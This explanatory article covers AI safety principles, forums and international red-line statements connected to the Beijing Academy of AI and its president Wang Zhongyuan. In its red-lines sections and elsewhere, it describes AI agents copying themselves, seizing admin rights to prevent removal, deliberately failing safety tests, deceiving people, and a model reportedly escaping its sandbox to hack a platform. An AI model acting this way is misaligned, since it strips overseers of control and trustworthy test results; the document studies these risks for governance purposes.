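# AI safety research and statements at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence under Wang Zhongyuan

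## From 2018 to 2023: BAAI, the Beijing AI Principles and the first alignment forum

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), known in Chinese as Zhiyuan (智源研究院), is a non-profit research institute in Beijing. Founded in 2018, it develops large AI models and releases many of them as open source. Wang Zhongyuan, a computer scientist from the Chinese internet industry, has been its president since February 2024. BAAI also works on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from people misusing AI systems or losing control of them. It led the release of the Beijing AI Principles in 2019, and in June 2023 it devoted a full day of its annual conference to the risks of very advanced AI. Since Wang took over, he has signed international statements on those risks, and BAAI and its partners have released FlagSafe, a safety platform for large models.

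Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A capable system can still be badly aligned, for instance if it flatters users who wanted an honest answer. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that misuse of AI, or loss of human control over it, causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure as an example and separates such risks from more immediate concerns like bias and privacy violations. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) explains that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, in the sense of human control over AI, and security, in the sense of cybersecurity and content control. A Chinese institute that reports work on *anquan* may therefore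 mean either.

### The institute and its leaders

BAAI is not independent of the state, although it is labelled a non-profit. In 2019 Packt Hub, a technology news site, named the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government as BAAI's backers, and Singer and colleagues class it among China's government-backed research centres. A deputy minister of science and technology and a deputy mayor of Beijing both spoke at the opening of its 2023 conference, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. The state-run Global Times, in *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), called it a private non-profit, which may well describe its legal form.

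The institute became known for WuDao, a series of large models that it began before ChatGPT. At the June 2023 conference it released WuDao 3.0, which included the Aquila language models, the image and text model Emu, and FlagEval, a model evaluation platform. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* reported that FlagEval scored models on accuracy, efficiency and robustness with more than 84,000 questions. These criteria mostly measured how well a model works, and robustness was the closest to safety. BAAI has continued to build models that handle several kinds of data. In February 2026 *Nature* published BAAI's paper on a single model for text, images and video, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*.

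BAAI's president (院长), a title also translated as "director" or "dean", runs the institute. The chairman is a different person, who under the usual arrangement at Chinese institutes heads the council above the president. Zhang Hongjiang, a former Microsoft technology executive, was BAAI's founding chairman. Huang Tiejun, a professor of computer science at Peking University, was president until early 2024 and is now chairman. Huang has said far more in public about advanced AI than most Chinese laboratory heads, but he does not speak for Wang.

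According to labindex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, a directory entry that cites no sources, Wang took all his degrees at Renmin University of China and then worked at Microsoft Research Asia, Facebook, the delivery company Meituan and the video company Kuaishou, mainly on language processing and search. He left a post as a vice-president of technology at Kuaishou to succeed Huang as president of BAAI in February 2024. The principles, the open letter and the forum described below all predate his presidency.

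### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI released the principles on 25 May 2019. Peking University, Tsinghua University, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Institute of Computing Technology endorsed them the same day. An industry alliance whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also endorsed them that day. Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation was the lead drafter. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) called him "BAAI director", although he was not BAAI's president. Zeng told Xinhua that the principles expressed a willingness to open a dialogue with the rest of the world.

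The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* contain fifteen points in three groups. Seven concern research and development: AI should do good, serve humanity, be responsible, control risks, be ethical, be diverse and inclusive, and be open and shared. Three concern use: users should know enough to operate a system as its designers intended, people affected by a system should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data, and education should help people adapt. The last five concern governance, from employment to long-term planning.

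Three of the clauses matter most for catastrophic risk:

- **Control Risks** asks developers to keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of their systems. The stated purpose is to protect the data, the system itself and the surroundings in which it operates. Robustness here means that a system goes on working properly under unusual or hostile conditions, and controllability that people can direct or stop it.
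- **Harmony and Cooperation** seeks to avoid a "malicious AI race". The text does not define one, but the worry is a familiar one: rivals who fear falling behind have a reason to skimp on precautions. The clause also proposes a remedy, a "global and comprehensive" system of governance that crosses disciplines, organisations and regions and in which the participants share their experience.
- **Long-term Planning** encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of task, and of superintelligence, which would surpass them. It also asks for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial in the future.

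Long-term Planning was the most unusual of these. Singer and colleagues date the first significant appearance of catastrophic risk in Chinese policy to 2021, when the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. Two years earlier, BAAI and its partners had called for research on superintelligence in a public document, but they did not propose any limit on building it.

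The principles set no level of capability at which a developer must stop, report or take extra care, and they prescribe no tests that a model must pass before release. Nobody is assigned to check whether endorsers comply, and there is no penalty for those who don't. Most of the verbs are "should" and "encouraged". The drafters seem to have known that detail was missing, since they called for more specific guidelines in particular fields in one governance clause and for revisions as the technology changes in another. In the second clause they also warned against measures that hinder AI's proper use, so it could justify loosening rules as easily as tightening them.

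TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) described the document as bland on the surface but still a contribution to the global discussion. The later *New report on the state of AI safety in China* was harsher about Chinese laboratories as a whole. It described the ethics principles that many of them issued from 2018 onwards as fairly general, with nothing specific on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced systems of their day. The Beijing text fits that description, apart from its clause on AGI and superintelligence. It is best read as a list of aims to compare with what BAAI did later.

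### The pause letter of March 2023

For several years after 2019, Chinese regulators focused mainly on content, especially on keeping politically unwelcome material out of what algorithms recommended or generated. By 2023, the discussion among Chinese scientists had widened to include the dangers of future systems. An American open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), then forced some of them to take a position. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check.

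Huang Tiejun, then BAAI's president, signed it, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the views of three senior Chinese researchers. The essay names no other BAAI leader as a signatory. Huang signed as an individual, not on behalf of the institute. Zeng Yi also signed. He told the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* that he did so because companies were rushing to build large models while few of them said how they would guard against the risks (Shen, 2023). He thought six months was too short to finish that work, but better than no preparation.

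A sizeable minority in China shared their view. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), co-written by Zeng, reported an online survey of 566 people conducted in the days after the letter appeared. About 33% supported a pause of some kind, 31% opposed it and 30% thought it would have no effect. Among respondents who worked on large models, opposition rose to 46%, yet 81% of that group wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. An anonymous online questionnaire is weak evidence of opinion across a country, but this one suggests that Huang, who ran a laboratory that built large models, disagreed with many of his peers about the pause and was much closer to them on the need for rules.

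The signature had little practical effect on BAAI, because the letter covered only systems stronger than GPT-4. The Aquila models that BAAI released less than three months later had 7 and 33 billion parameters and were not that strong.

### The forum of 10 June 2023

More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part in the BAAI Conference, the institute's annual meeting, that June, some of them by video. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, co-hosted and moderated the conference's "AI Safety and Alignment" forum. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* lists speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI itself. According to Sixth Tone, this was the first BAAI Conference to set aside a full day for the risks of AGI. The institute deserves credit for hosting the forum, but guest speakers made most of the arguments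 that drew attention.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened the forum by video. He said AI systems might exceed human expertise in nearly every domain within ten years, and called AGI safety "one of the most important areas for us to find common ground". He proposed that countries first agree on international norms and standards through a process open to all of them, and then build trust, in a way that others could verify, that powerful systems were being developed safely. He admitted that this would be hard, and suggested that scientists begin by sharing technical advances in safety while respecting each other's intellectual property. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as a precedent. He also asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment, and described scalable oversight, a line of alignment research in which AI systems help people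 supervise other AI systems.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, gave the closing talk and was much gloomier. He compared digital computing, which stores what a network has learned as numbers that outlast any particular piece of hardware, with what he called mortal computation, in which the learning depends on the physical quirks of one device. Mortal computation saves a great deal of energy but ties the knowledge to that device. Hinton had come to think that digital networks might overtake human intelligence much sooner than he once believed. Deception frightened him most. He argued that a system that is very good at deceiving people does not need to act in the world itself because it can persuade people to act for it, and he could see no way to prevent this. He found some hope in the fact that AI systems did not evolve and so may lack the aggressive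 drives of animals that did, but he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook, spoke with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Russell did not think AGI had arrived, and he saw large language models as one piece of a puzzle whose final shape nobody knew. Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports his complaint that the models' makers could not explain them. He 
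contrasted them with aircraft engineers, who can show how the wings and engines keep a plane in the air, whereas the builders of a language model cannot list its properties or trace them to what happens inside it. He said companies were still competing with no apparent restraint and had made clear that they would not stop, so people might lose control of their future as gorillas had lost control of theirs to humans.

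Yao focused more on the people behind AI systems. He thought a system that seems to nudge its users may be carrying out its owner's hidden wishes, so humans had to settle their own conflicts before they could hope to control AI. He saw only a short time to agree on governance, before AGI existed and an arms race began. This is close to the race clause in the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, but it adds a deadline.

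Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not share the alarm. In another session of the conference, he argued that existing systems were nowhere near human-level intelligence because they learned from text alone and could not reason or plan as people do. He also expected future systems to be controllable, since their designers would write the objectives that drove them. Russell could have accepted the first point, as he also thought important pieces were missing. The two camps disagree about the second because LeCun assumed that engineers can specify an objective correctly and that the system will then pursue it, which alignment researchers doubt.

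### Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang on AI risk

The forum's speaker from BAAI was Huang, who focused on the difficulty of controlling an entity more intelligent than its makers. He argued that people knew too little about building safe AI to treat the question as closed.

As early as 2015, he wrote that there was no fundamental obstacle to a "superbrain" that surpassed the human one. On the whole he welcomed the prospect, though he acknowledged that it might bring "angels or devils". In a 2021 paper, he and six colleagues traced the dangers of AGI to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that escapes control. The remedies they proposed were a better understanding of AI systems, alignment and control, and technical standards. According to the essay that reports his signature, the paper is muddled in places, partly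 because it uses "consciousness" to mean a useful ability to learn in one section and evasion of human control in another.

By 2025 Huang had not disowned the pause, but his emphasis had shifted to speeding up defences while capabilities advanced. He said the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. According to the essay, BAAI's own spending did not seem to follow this advice, since the institute had not been a major producer of safety research. Singer and colleagues count BAAI among the Chinese bodies that have done substantial work on safety evaluations, though they add that the quality and nature of such evaluations in China are sometimes unclear. The two judgements are compatible, because an institute can test models for safety without doing much research on how to make them safe.

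Zhang Hongjiang's clearest statements came somewhat after the forum. In October 2023 he signed the first joint statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Tsinghua AIR, a research institute at Tsinghua University, described him in its announcement as an adviser to BAAI. In March 2024, a month after Wang took office, Zhang told a panel in Beijing he had heard that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes into safety. He asked whether AI should not spend 10% or 15%, since it too might lead to human extinction. He added that open-source models were easier to check than closed ones, and that every model should pass a safety certification before release. Bit Wise translated the discussion in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024). The 2019 principles contain nothing equivalent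 to the spending share or the certification.

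## From March 2024: the international statements on catastrophic risk that Wang signed

BAAI co-hosted the second IDAIS meeting with the Safe AI Forum in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, about a month after Wang became BAAI's president. The Forum runs the series and was then a project of FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included three Turing Award winners (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao) and two governance scholars, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Toronto. Zhang Hongjiang and Huang Tiejun also took part, both from BAAI.

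The scientists spent the first day discussing their research agendas and possible regulation, then agreed on a joint statement. On the second day they took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, but did not name the officials or mention any promises from them. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, described "remarkable agreement" on the red lines.

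Wang, Huang and Zhang all signed the statement, giving BAAI three of the 24 signatories. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that it was more surprising to see the signatures of Zhang Peng, who heads the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Neither had previously voiced much concern about the most advanced systems.

### The five red lines

A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should be allowed to show, whoever builds it. It applies however useful the system is, whereas most safety rules let a developer weigh risks against benefits. Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the 2019 principles, also signed in Beijing. In a paper on the concept, Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue that red lines should constrain advanced AI and the people and organisations responsible for it.

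IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a non-exhaustive list of five red lines. The first, on autonomous replication or improvement, is that an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, would cross this line if it copied its own model files to a server it had rented. It would also cross the line if it trained a stronger successor without permission, because the rule covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

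On power seeking, the signatories said that no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". For example, an agent that maintains a company's computers might give itself administrator rights that its task does not require, then use them to stop staff from removing it. "Unduly" is hard to apply, because an agent that runs an investment fund has to make money for its client, and the statement has no test for when such gains become undue.

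The red line on weapons prohibits AI systems from substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A chatbot would cross it by enabling someone with no training in chemistry to plan the production of a nerve agent, but probably not by repeating what is in a school textbook. To distinguish these cases, testers have to compare what people can do with and without the system.

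The signatories' limit on cyberattacks covers only those that a system carries out autonomously and that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. An agent that broke into a bank and emptied its accounts, with nobody directing the steps, would cross this line. This leaves a considerable gap, because a model that wrote the same malicious code for a human hacker would not cross it, although the bank would lose just as much.

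The line on deception prohibits only systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross one of the other four lines. A model would cross it by recognising a safety test and deliberately failing the questions on pathogens, since the testers would underestimate its abilities, but not by lying to a customer about a refund. The other four lines depend on this one because regulators cannot rely on tests that a system can cheat on.

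The wording on replication, cyberattacks and deception covers what a system is *able* to do, which makes it stricter than it may look. A system that could copy itself without help would cross the line even if it never did so. The wording on power seeking covers actions instead. Developers can test for an ability before they release a model, but they may learn of an action only after it has caused harm.

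### Registration, proof and a third of the budget

The signatories asked governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. The statement gives no figures for these thresholds. Registration would let each government know which advanced systems existed in its territory and give it ways to stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and an international audit would check them. Countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets.

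Scientists were to develop ways to test for the red lines before there was any real risk of a system crossing them. These would combine red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, with automated tests that people oversee. Developers would bear the burden of showing convincingly that their systems would stay within the lines, and could use experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to do so.

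The signatories suggested technical cooperation through visiting researcher programmes, workshops and conferences. They also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. BAAI develops models with government backing, so its three signatories were also asking this of their own institute. The signatories set no deadline and did not define what counts as safety spending. In the same month, Zhang Hongjiang proposed 10% or 15%, which AI Safety in China pointed out was well short of the third he had signed for.

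### Venice, September 2024

The Safe AI Forum held the next meeting in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, this time with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. IDAIS lists Wang, with his post at BAAI, as a signatory of both the Beijing and the Venice statements. Zhang Hongjiang also signed both. IDAIS lists Huang only for the Beijing statement.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argued that the risks from AI cross borders, so safety benefits every country, whoever pays for it. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay. The statement asked states to cooperate on safety as an academic and technical field, separate from their competition over AI capabilities, and made three proposals.

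The signatories wanted emergency preparedness to begin with national authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure each country adopted a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure of information about models, and tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. The authorities would also report incidents and draw up contingency plans. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

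The safety assurance framework was a way of applying the Beijing red lines. Scientists would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to persuade the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories thought testing was not enough for these more capable models because it gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

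If a model came close to copying itself without help in a test, its developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the model would not do so in use. Independent auditors would need access to staff, systems and records to check it. A state could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before any further training. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

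The signatories proposed independent research on methods that would confirm a claim about a model without exposing its secrets, such as audit trails in software or mechanisms built into AI chips. A government that promises to restrain its developers wants to know whether other governments do the same, but no developer will open its files to a foreign rival. States, companies and philanthropists would pay for the research through a series of global funds.

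The signatories apparently discussed how large the funds should become. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels reproduced a version in which the funds would eventually reach a third of AI research and development, where the official text has "a significant fraction". Gardels's version also lacks the requirement that a safety case be quantitative. It seems likely that this was an earlier draft, in which case the signatories later removed the specific funding target and added the quantitative requirement.

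### Shanghai and London

IDAIS met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The Safe AI Forum's partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and BAAI was not a host. The signatories declared that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for safety evaluations before and after release, red lines whose observance an international body could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

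An unofficial copy of IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 Shanghai signatories. Wang, Huang and Zhang Hongjiang are not among them, nor is anyone else from BAAI. The list may be incomplete, since the same page omits Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua from the Venice signatories, although IDAIS marks him as one elsewhere.

Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Russell in its text, so it doesn't settle whether Wang signed the London statement of April 2026. The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University institute were the hosts, so BAAI had no organising role there either.

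The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, dealt with people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. It partly filled the gap in the Beijing statement's line on cyberattacks. The signatories expected that within a year, groups and individuals with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They wrote that leading systems could already find and exploit flaws in "every major operating system and browser". In Beijing the scientists had wanted tests ready before the danger arrived, but two years later they thought some damage was likely because preparation had lagged.

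Some of the signatories' advice would affect BAAI if its models reached the frontier, since it releases many of them as open source. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces. The London signatories wanted a legal compact under which models with advanced cyber capabilities would be tested before release, and delayed if necessary. For open models, they also recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, though they did not consider this a lasting solution by itself.

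### Compared with the Beijing AI Principles

The two statements Wang signed cover fewer topics than the 2019 principles but are much more specific about most of the topics they cover.

| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Beijing and Venice statements, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Control Risks: make systems more robust, reliable and controllable | Five red lines; a safety case for models above early-warning thresholds |
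| Be responsible | Developers carry the burden of proof; engineers could owe the public a personal duty, as doctors do |
| Be open and shared | Broad access to AI's benefits, but limits on the spread of the most dangerous technologies |
| Harmony and Cooperation: avoid a "malicious AI race" | Registration, matching national rules, international audits, loss of market access |
| Adapt the rules and write more detailed ones for particular fields | A list of red lines for later meetings to extend; regular updates to verification methods |
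| Long-term Planning: study the risks of AGI and superintelligence | A third of research budgets for safety; shared research funds; an international regime to prevent the most dangerous models |
| Consent, education, employment, diversity | No equivalent |

The Control Risks clause changed the most. Any improvement in reliability would satisfy the 2019 version, so it would be hard to show that a developer had broken it. A red line at least describes a violation, although "unduly" and "substantially" leave room for argument. The aim of Long-term Planning also changed, from studying superintelligence in 2019 to preventing the development of some models altogether in the Venice statement.

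The 2024 statements are more restrictive about openness than the 2019 principles, which is awkward for an institute known for open models. BAAI released the principles itself, but its leaders signed the statements as individuals, with their posts beside their names. Wang and Zhang signed both statements, while Huang signed only the Beijing one. Like the principles, the statements have no means of enforcement of their own, since everything in them depends on governments that did not sign.

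### Whether the signatures matter

AI Safety in China noted that the Beijing statement did not commit Zhipu AI or ByteDance to any concrete safety measure. The same is true of BAAI, and Wang could sign both texts without changing how he ran the institute. The wider debate about red lines has not ended in agreement either. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) discusses lines on mass manipulation, critical infrastructure and autonomous weapons, among others, which had notable support among the participants but not full consensus.

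Supporters reply that agreement among scientists makes it easier to establish rules later. Gardels, who edits the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards. He credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other agreements. This precedent is a good reason for patience, but governments had strong reasons of their own to limit nuclear weapons, so the scientists' influence is hard to measure.

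More direct evidence comes from China. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris, as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese experts who took part in international discussions of catastrophic risk and then promoted the subject at home. They name its key figures as Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, all of whom signed both the Beijing and Venice statements. They took a speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that the group might be influencing China's leaders.

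That partly supports the reply. International dialogue seems to have helped produce an organisation, but as of June 2025 Singer and colleagues had not seen it lead to substantive safety rules in China, such as rigorous testing of frontier models. Governments have since held talks more often, but this has not necessarily brought them closer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) describes a UN dialogue on AI governance that brought together all 193 member states while the US and China were moving apart. The signatures are therefore better evidence of what Wang was willing to endorse in public than of what BAAI or any government would do.

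### BAAI in Chinese and international safety bodies

BAAI is a member of CnAISDA, together with Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. The association is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad on these risks and advises the government. It does not test models itself, although BAAI and some other members do. Singer and colleagues consider Tsinghua its centre, and its address and telephone number are there, so there is little sign that BAAI leads it. In July 2025 the association hosted a plenary at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first at that event to focus on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

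BAAI played an even smaller part in the 2025 report of the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation. The report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, proposes a system centred on the United Nations. It lists Bu Yuyan of BAAI among its experts and contributors, a group that includes members of the conference's safety programme and people who supplied material or comments. Nobody from BAAI was a co-lead or in the writing group. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and several of the writers came from Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which is separate from BAAI.

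## From 2024 to 2026: Wang's speeches and interviews, and safety at the BAAI Conference

Wang traces his move to BAAI partly to a question from a child. He told the story in *AI浪潮录｜王仲远：功成不必在我，智源的朋友遍天下* (2026), an interview published on 30 November by the Beijing business outlet 贝壳财经 (Shell Finance). In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, he showed a class of third-graders how AI could write essays and solve maths problems, and a girl asked what they still had to learn if AI could do everything. ChatGPT had already shaken Wang, who expected AI to change society for decades. He wanted to work on new technology and make sure it did good, an aim that is also the first of the 2019 principles. He said he had begun to ask whether his generation would leave behind a better world or "a more uncertain" one.

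### How near and how serious Wang thinks the risks are

Wang once thought the superintelligent assistants of science fiction were forty or fifty years away. In 2023 he cut this estimate to four or five years, or 2027 to 2028. By November 2026 he thought some form of AGI was possible within a year or two and "may even have been achieved", because the latest models' work in programming, mathematics and science was already at that level. The 2019 principles had treated AGI as a matter for long-term planning.

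He was speaking mainly of the digital world. In the physical world, he said, AI still has a long way to go, because it has to work with a body, foresee how each movement changes its surroundings and learn new tasks at a reasonable cost. He gave the example of a cup of coffee and a capped bottle of water. People carry the coffee more carefully because knocking it over would ruin the carpet, while knocking over the bottle would do little damage. They have practised making such predictions since infancy, but robots cannot yet make them.

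Wang's strongest warning was about these robots. He said that a robot bringing an old person a glass of water might spill it, or the water might be scalding. Harm in the digital world can sometimes be repaired, he said, but harm in the physical world may be "completely irreparable". A scalding is serious but far from a catastrophic risk. In the interview, Wang did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe or mention deception, self-copying or weapons, all of which are in the Beijing statement he signed in 2024. Most of the questions were about his career, world models and young researchers, so these omissions do not mean that he has changed his mind.

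Zhang Hongjiang, who signed the same statement, worries more about software. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cheng (程, 2026) reports in *专访张宏江：全球对AI安全科研的经费投入远远不够* that Zhang feared AI had already crossed some of the red lines. He was most troubled that nobody had designed the model to do harm. The case complicates Wang's contrast between digital and physical harm, because if a model copied itself onto servers in many countries, that could be as hard to undo as a burn.

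### The safety research Wang wants

When Shell Finance asked whether safety was his personal concern or BAAI's job, Wang called it the institute's "historical responsibility". He said BAAI, as a non-profit, was looking at the necessary safety limits earlier than companies. He also announced an open day on physical AI for December 2026, where BAAI planned to release a dataset and standards for evaluating the safety of AI in the physical world.

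He gave no details of either. In general, a dataset of this kind gives testers a common set of situations, and a standard defines what counts as passing. For the glass of water, a test might vary the temperature, the shape of the glass and the strength of the person's grip, then check whether the robot waits, warns the person or spills.

According to Wang, BAAI's main research programme, on world models, also has a safety purpose. He defines world models as models that predict "the next physical state", whereas a language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. He argued that without such predictions, robots in factories and homes would behave in ways that people could not control. This is plausible, but prediction is a capability, and it makes a system safer only if the system also has the right aim. A robot could predict that a hot glass would burn someone and still hand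 it over if its training had rewarded only speed.

BAAI probably has some time to develop its tests. In *AI的下一场革命，智源“押注”世界模型* (罗, 2026), Wang told Luo that world models were about where language models had been in 2012. He said real-world data was scarce and researchers did not agree on what a world model was. Some built them around pixels, others around three-dimensional structure, visual representations or language. He thought enough data might accumulate in three to five years, and he did not expect BAAI's models, Physis and RoboBrain Orca, to be widely used in the physical world for at least three years.

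This agenda is closer to the 2019 Control Risks clause than to the 2024 red lines. In the two interviews, Wang did not ask for research on deceptive models or on interpreting models' internal workings, or repeat the call to spend a third of research budgets on safety.

### International cooperation

Wang said almost nothing about international cooperation in either interview. The closest he came was telling Shell Finance that the uncertainty AI brings "needs the joint efforts of our generation". His phrase in that interview's headline, that BAAI has friends all over the world, referred to researchers who had left to found companies such as Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. In June he told Luo that he hoped Chinese researchers would eventually lead the field of world models. A scientist can hope for that and also favour joint work on safety, as many of the IDAIS signatories presumably do. The two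 statements he signed are much better evidence of his views on cooperation than these interviews.

### The case for open models and the problem of recall

Wang told Luo that an open-source ecosystem was one of the core elements of how BAAI works, because sharing results and working with companies makes the road "wider and wider". This argument rests on his view that BAAI should take on research that universities cannot do and companies do not want to do, then pass mature projects to the market. Wang said BAAI had resembled OpenAI in its early years, when both were non-profits, but that OpenAI had turned commercial while BAAI had helped others to start companies. Open release extends that help to people with no connection to the institute.

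BAAI has released more than 200 models, which have been downloaded over a billion times, according to Barchart's *Unprecedented global momentum* (2026), a press release from the institute. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, promised at the 2025 conference to make the city a global centre for open-source sharing, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025).

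These arguments about progress and access do not address the main safety objection, which is that a developer cannot recall published weights. If a developer later discovers that its model can help users make nerve agents, it can correct only its own copy. Users can also do a little extra training to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. The automatic shutdown checks in the Venice statement would not help much, because a user who controls the computer can delete them.

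Zhang made part of this objection himself in September 2026, when he told Cheng that open-weight models are easier to fine-tune and therefore carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones. In March 2024 he had stressed that open models were easier to check. Both are true, because outside researchers can use access to the weights to look for faults, and criminals can use it to remove the safeguards.

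Wang did not answer the objection in either interview. He could reply that the danger from BAAI's language models is small, since he told Luo that the institute had finished exploring such models two years earlier and left them to companies like Zhipu AI. That reply is weaker for world models, because of his own point about irreparable harm. If a fault is found after robot makers have installed a model, BAAI cannot withdraw it from their machines. The planned safety tests would help if BAAI applied them before each release, but Wang did not tell Shell Finance whether it would.

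### The 2024 and 2025 conferences and the Entity List

Huang Tiejun, by then chairman, presented a scale of AGI development with a danger attached to each level at the 2024 BAAI Conference, the first under Wang's presidency. He went through the scale again at the 2026 conference. *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026), a report from 环球网, the Chinese-language website of the Global Times, set out the levels.

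| Level | What AI is like | What Huang expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worse than people at thinking | Already past; the main danger was misuse by people |
| 1 | Better than people at thinking | Happening now; people can "lie flat" and stop trying, or trust AI rationally |
| 2 | Better than people in the physical world too | Around 2035; people can no longer control it physically |
| 3 | Conscious | The "rise of the machines" |
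| 4 | Self-aware | Humans may become an inferior species |
| 5 | Free of human knowledge and the design of the brain | AGI may explore the universe alone |

Huang and Wang agree that AI will surpass people at thinking long before it surpasses them in the physical world. Huang goes much further and expects people to lose physical control of AI within about ten years. The upper levels are more speculative, since they depend on machine consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure.

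In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by American export rules, including advanced AI chips. A month earlier BAAI had helped found CnAISDA, whose tasks, according to Tsinghua University, include exchanges with AI safety institutes around the world.

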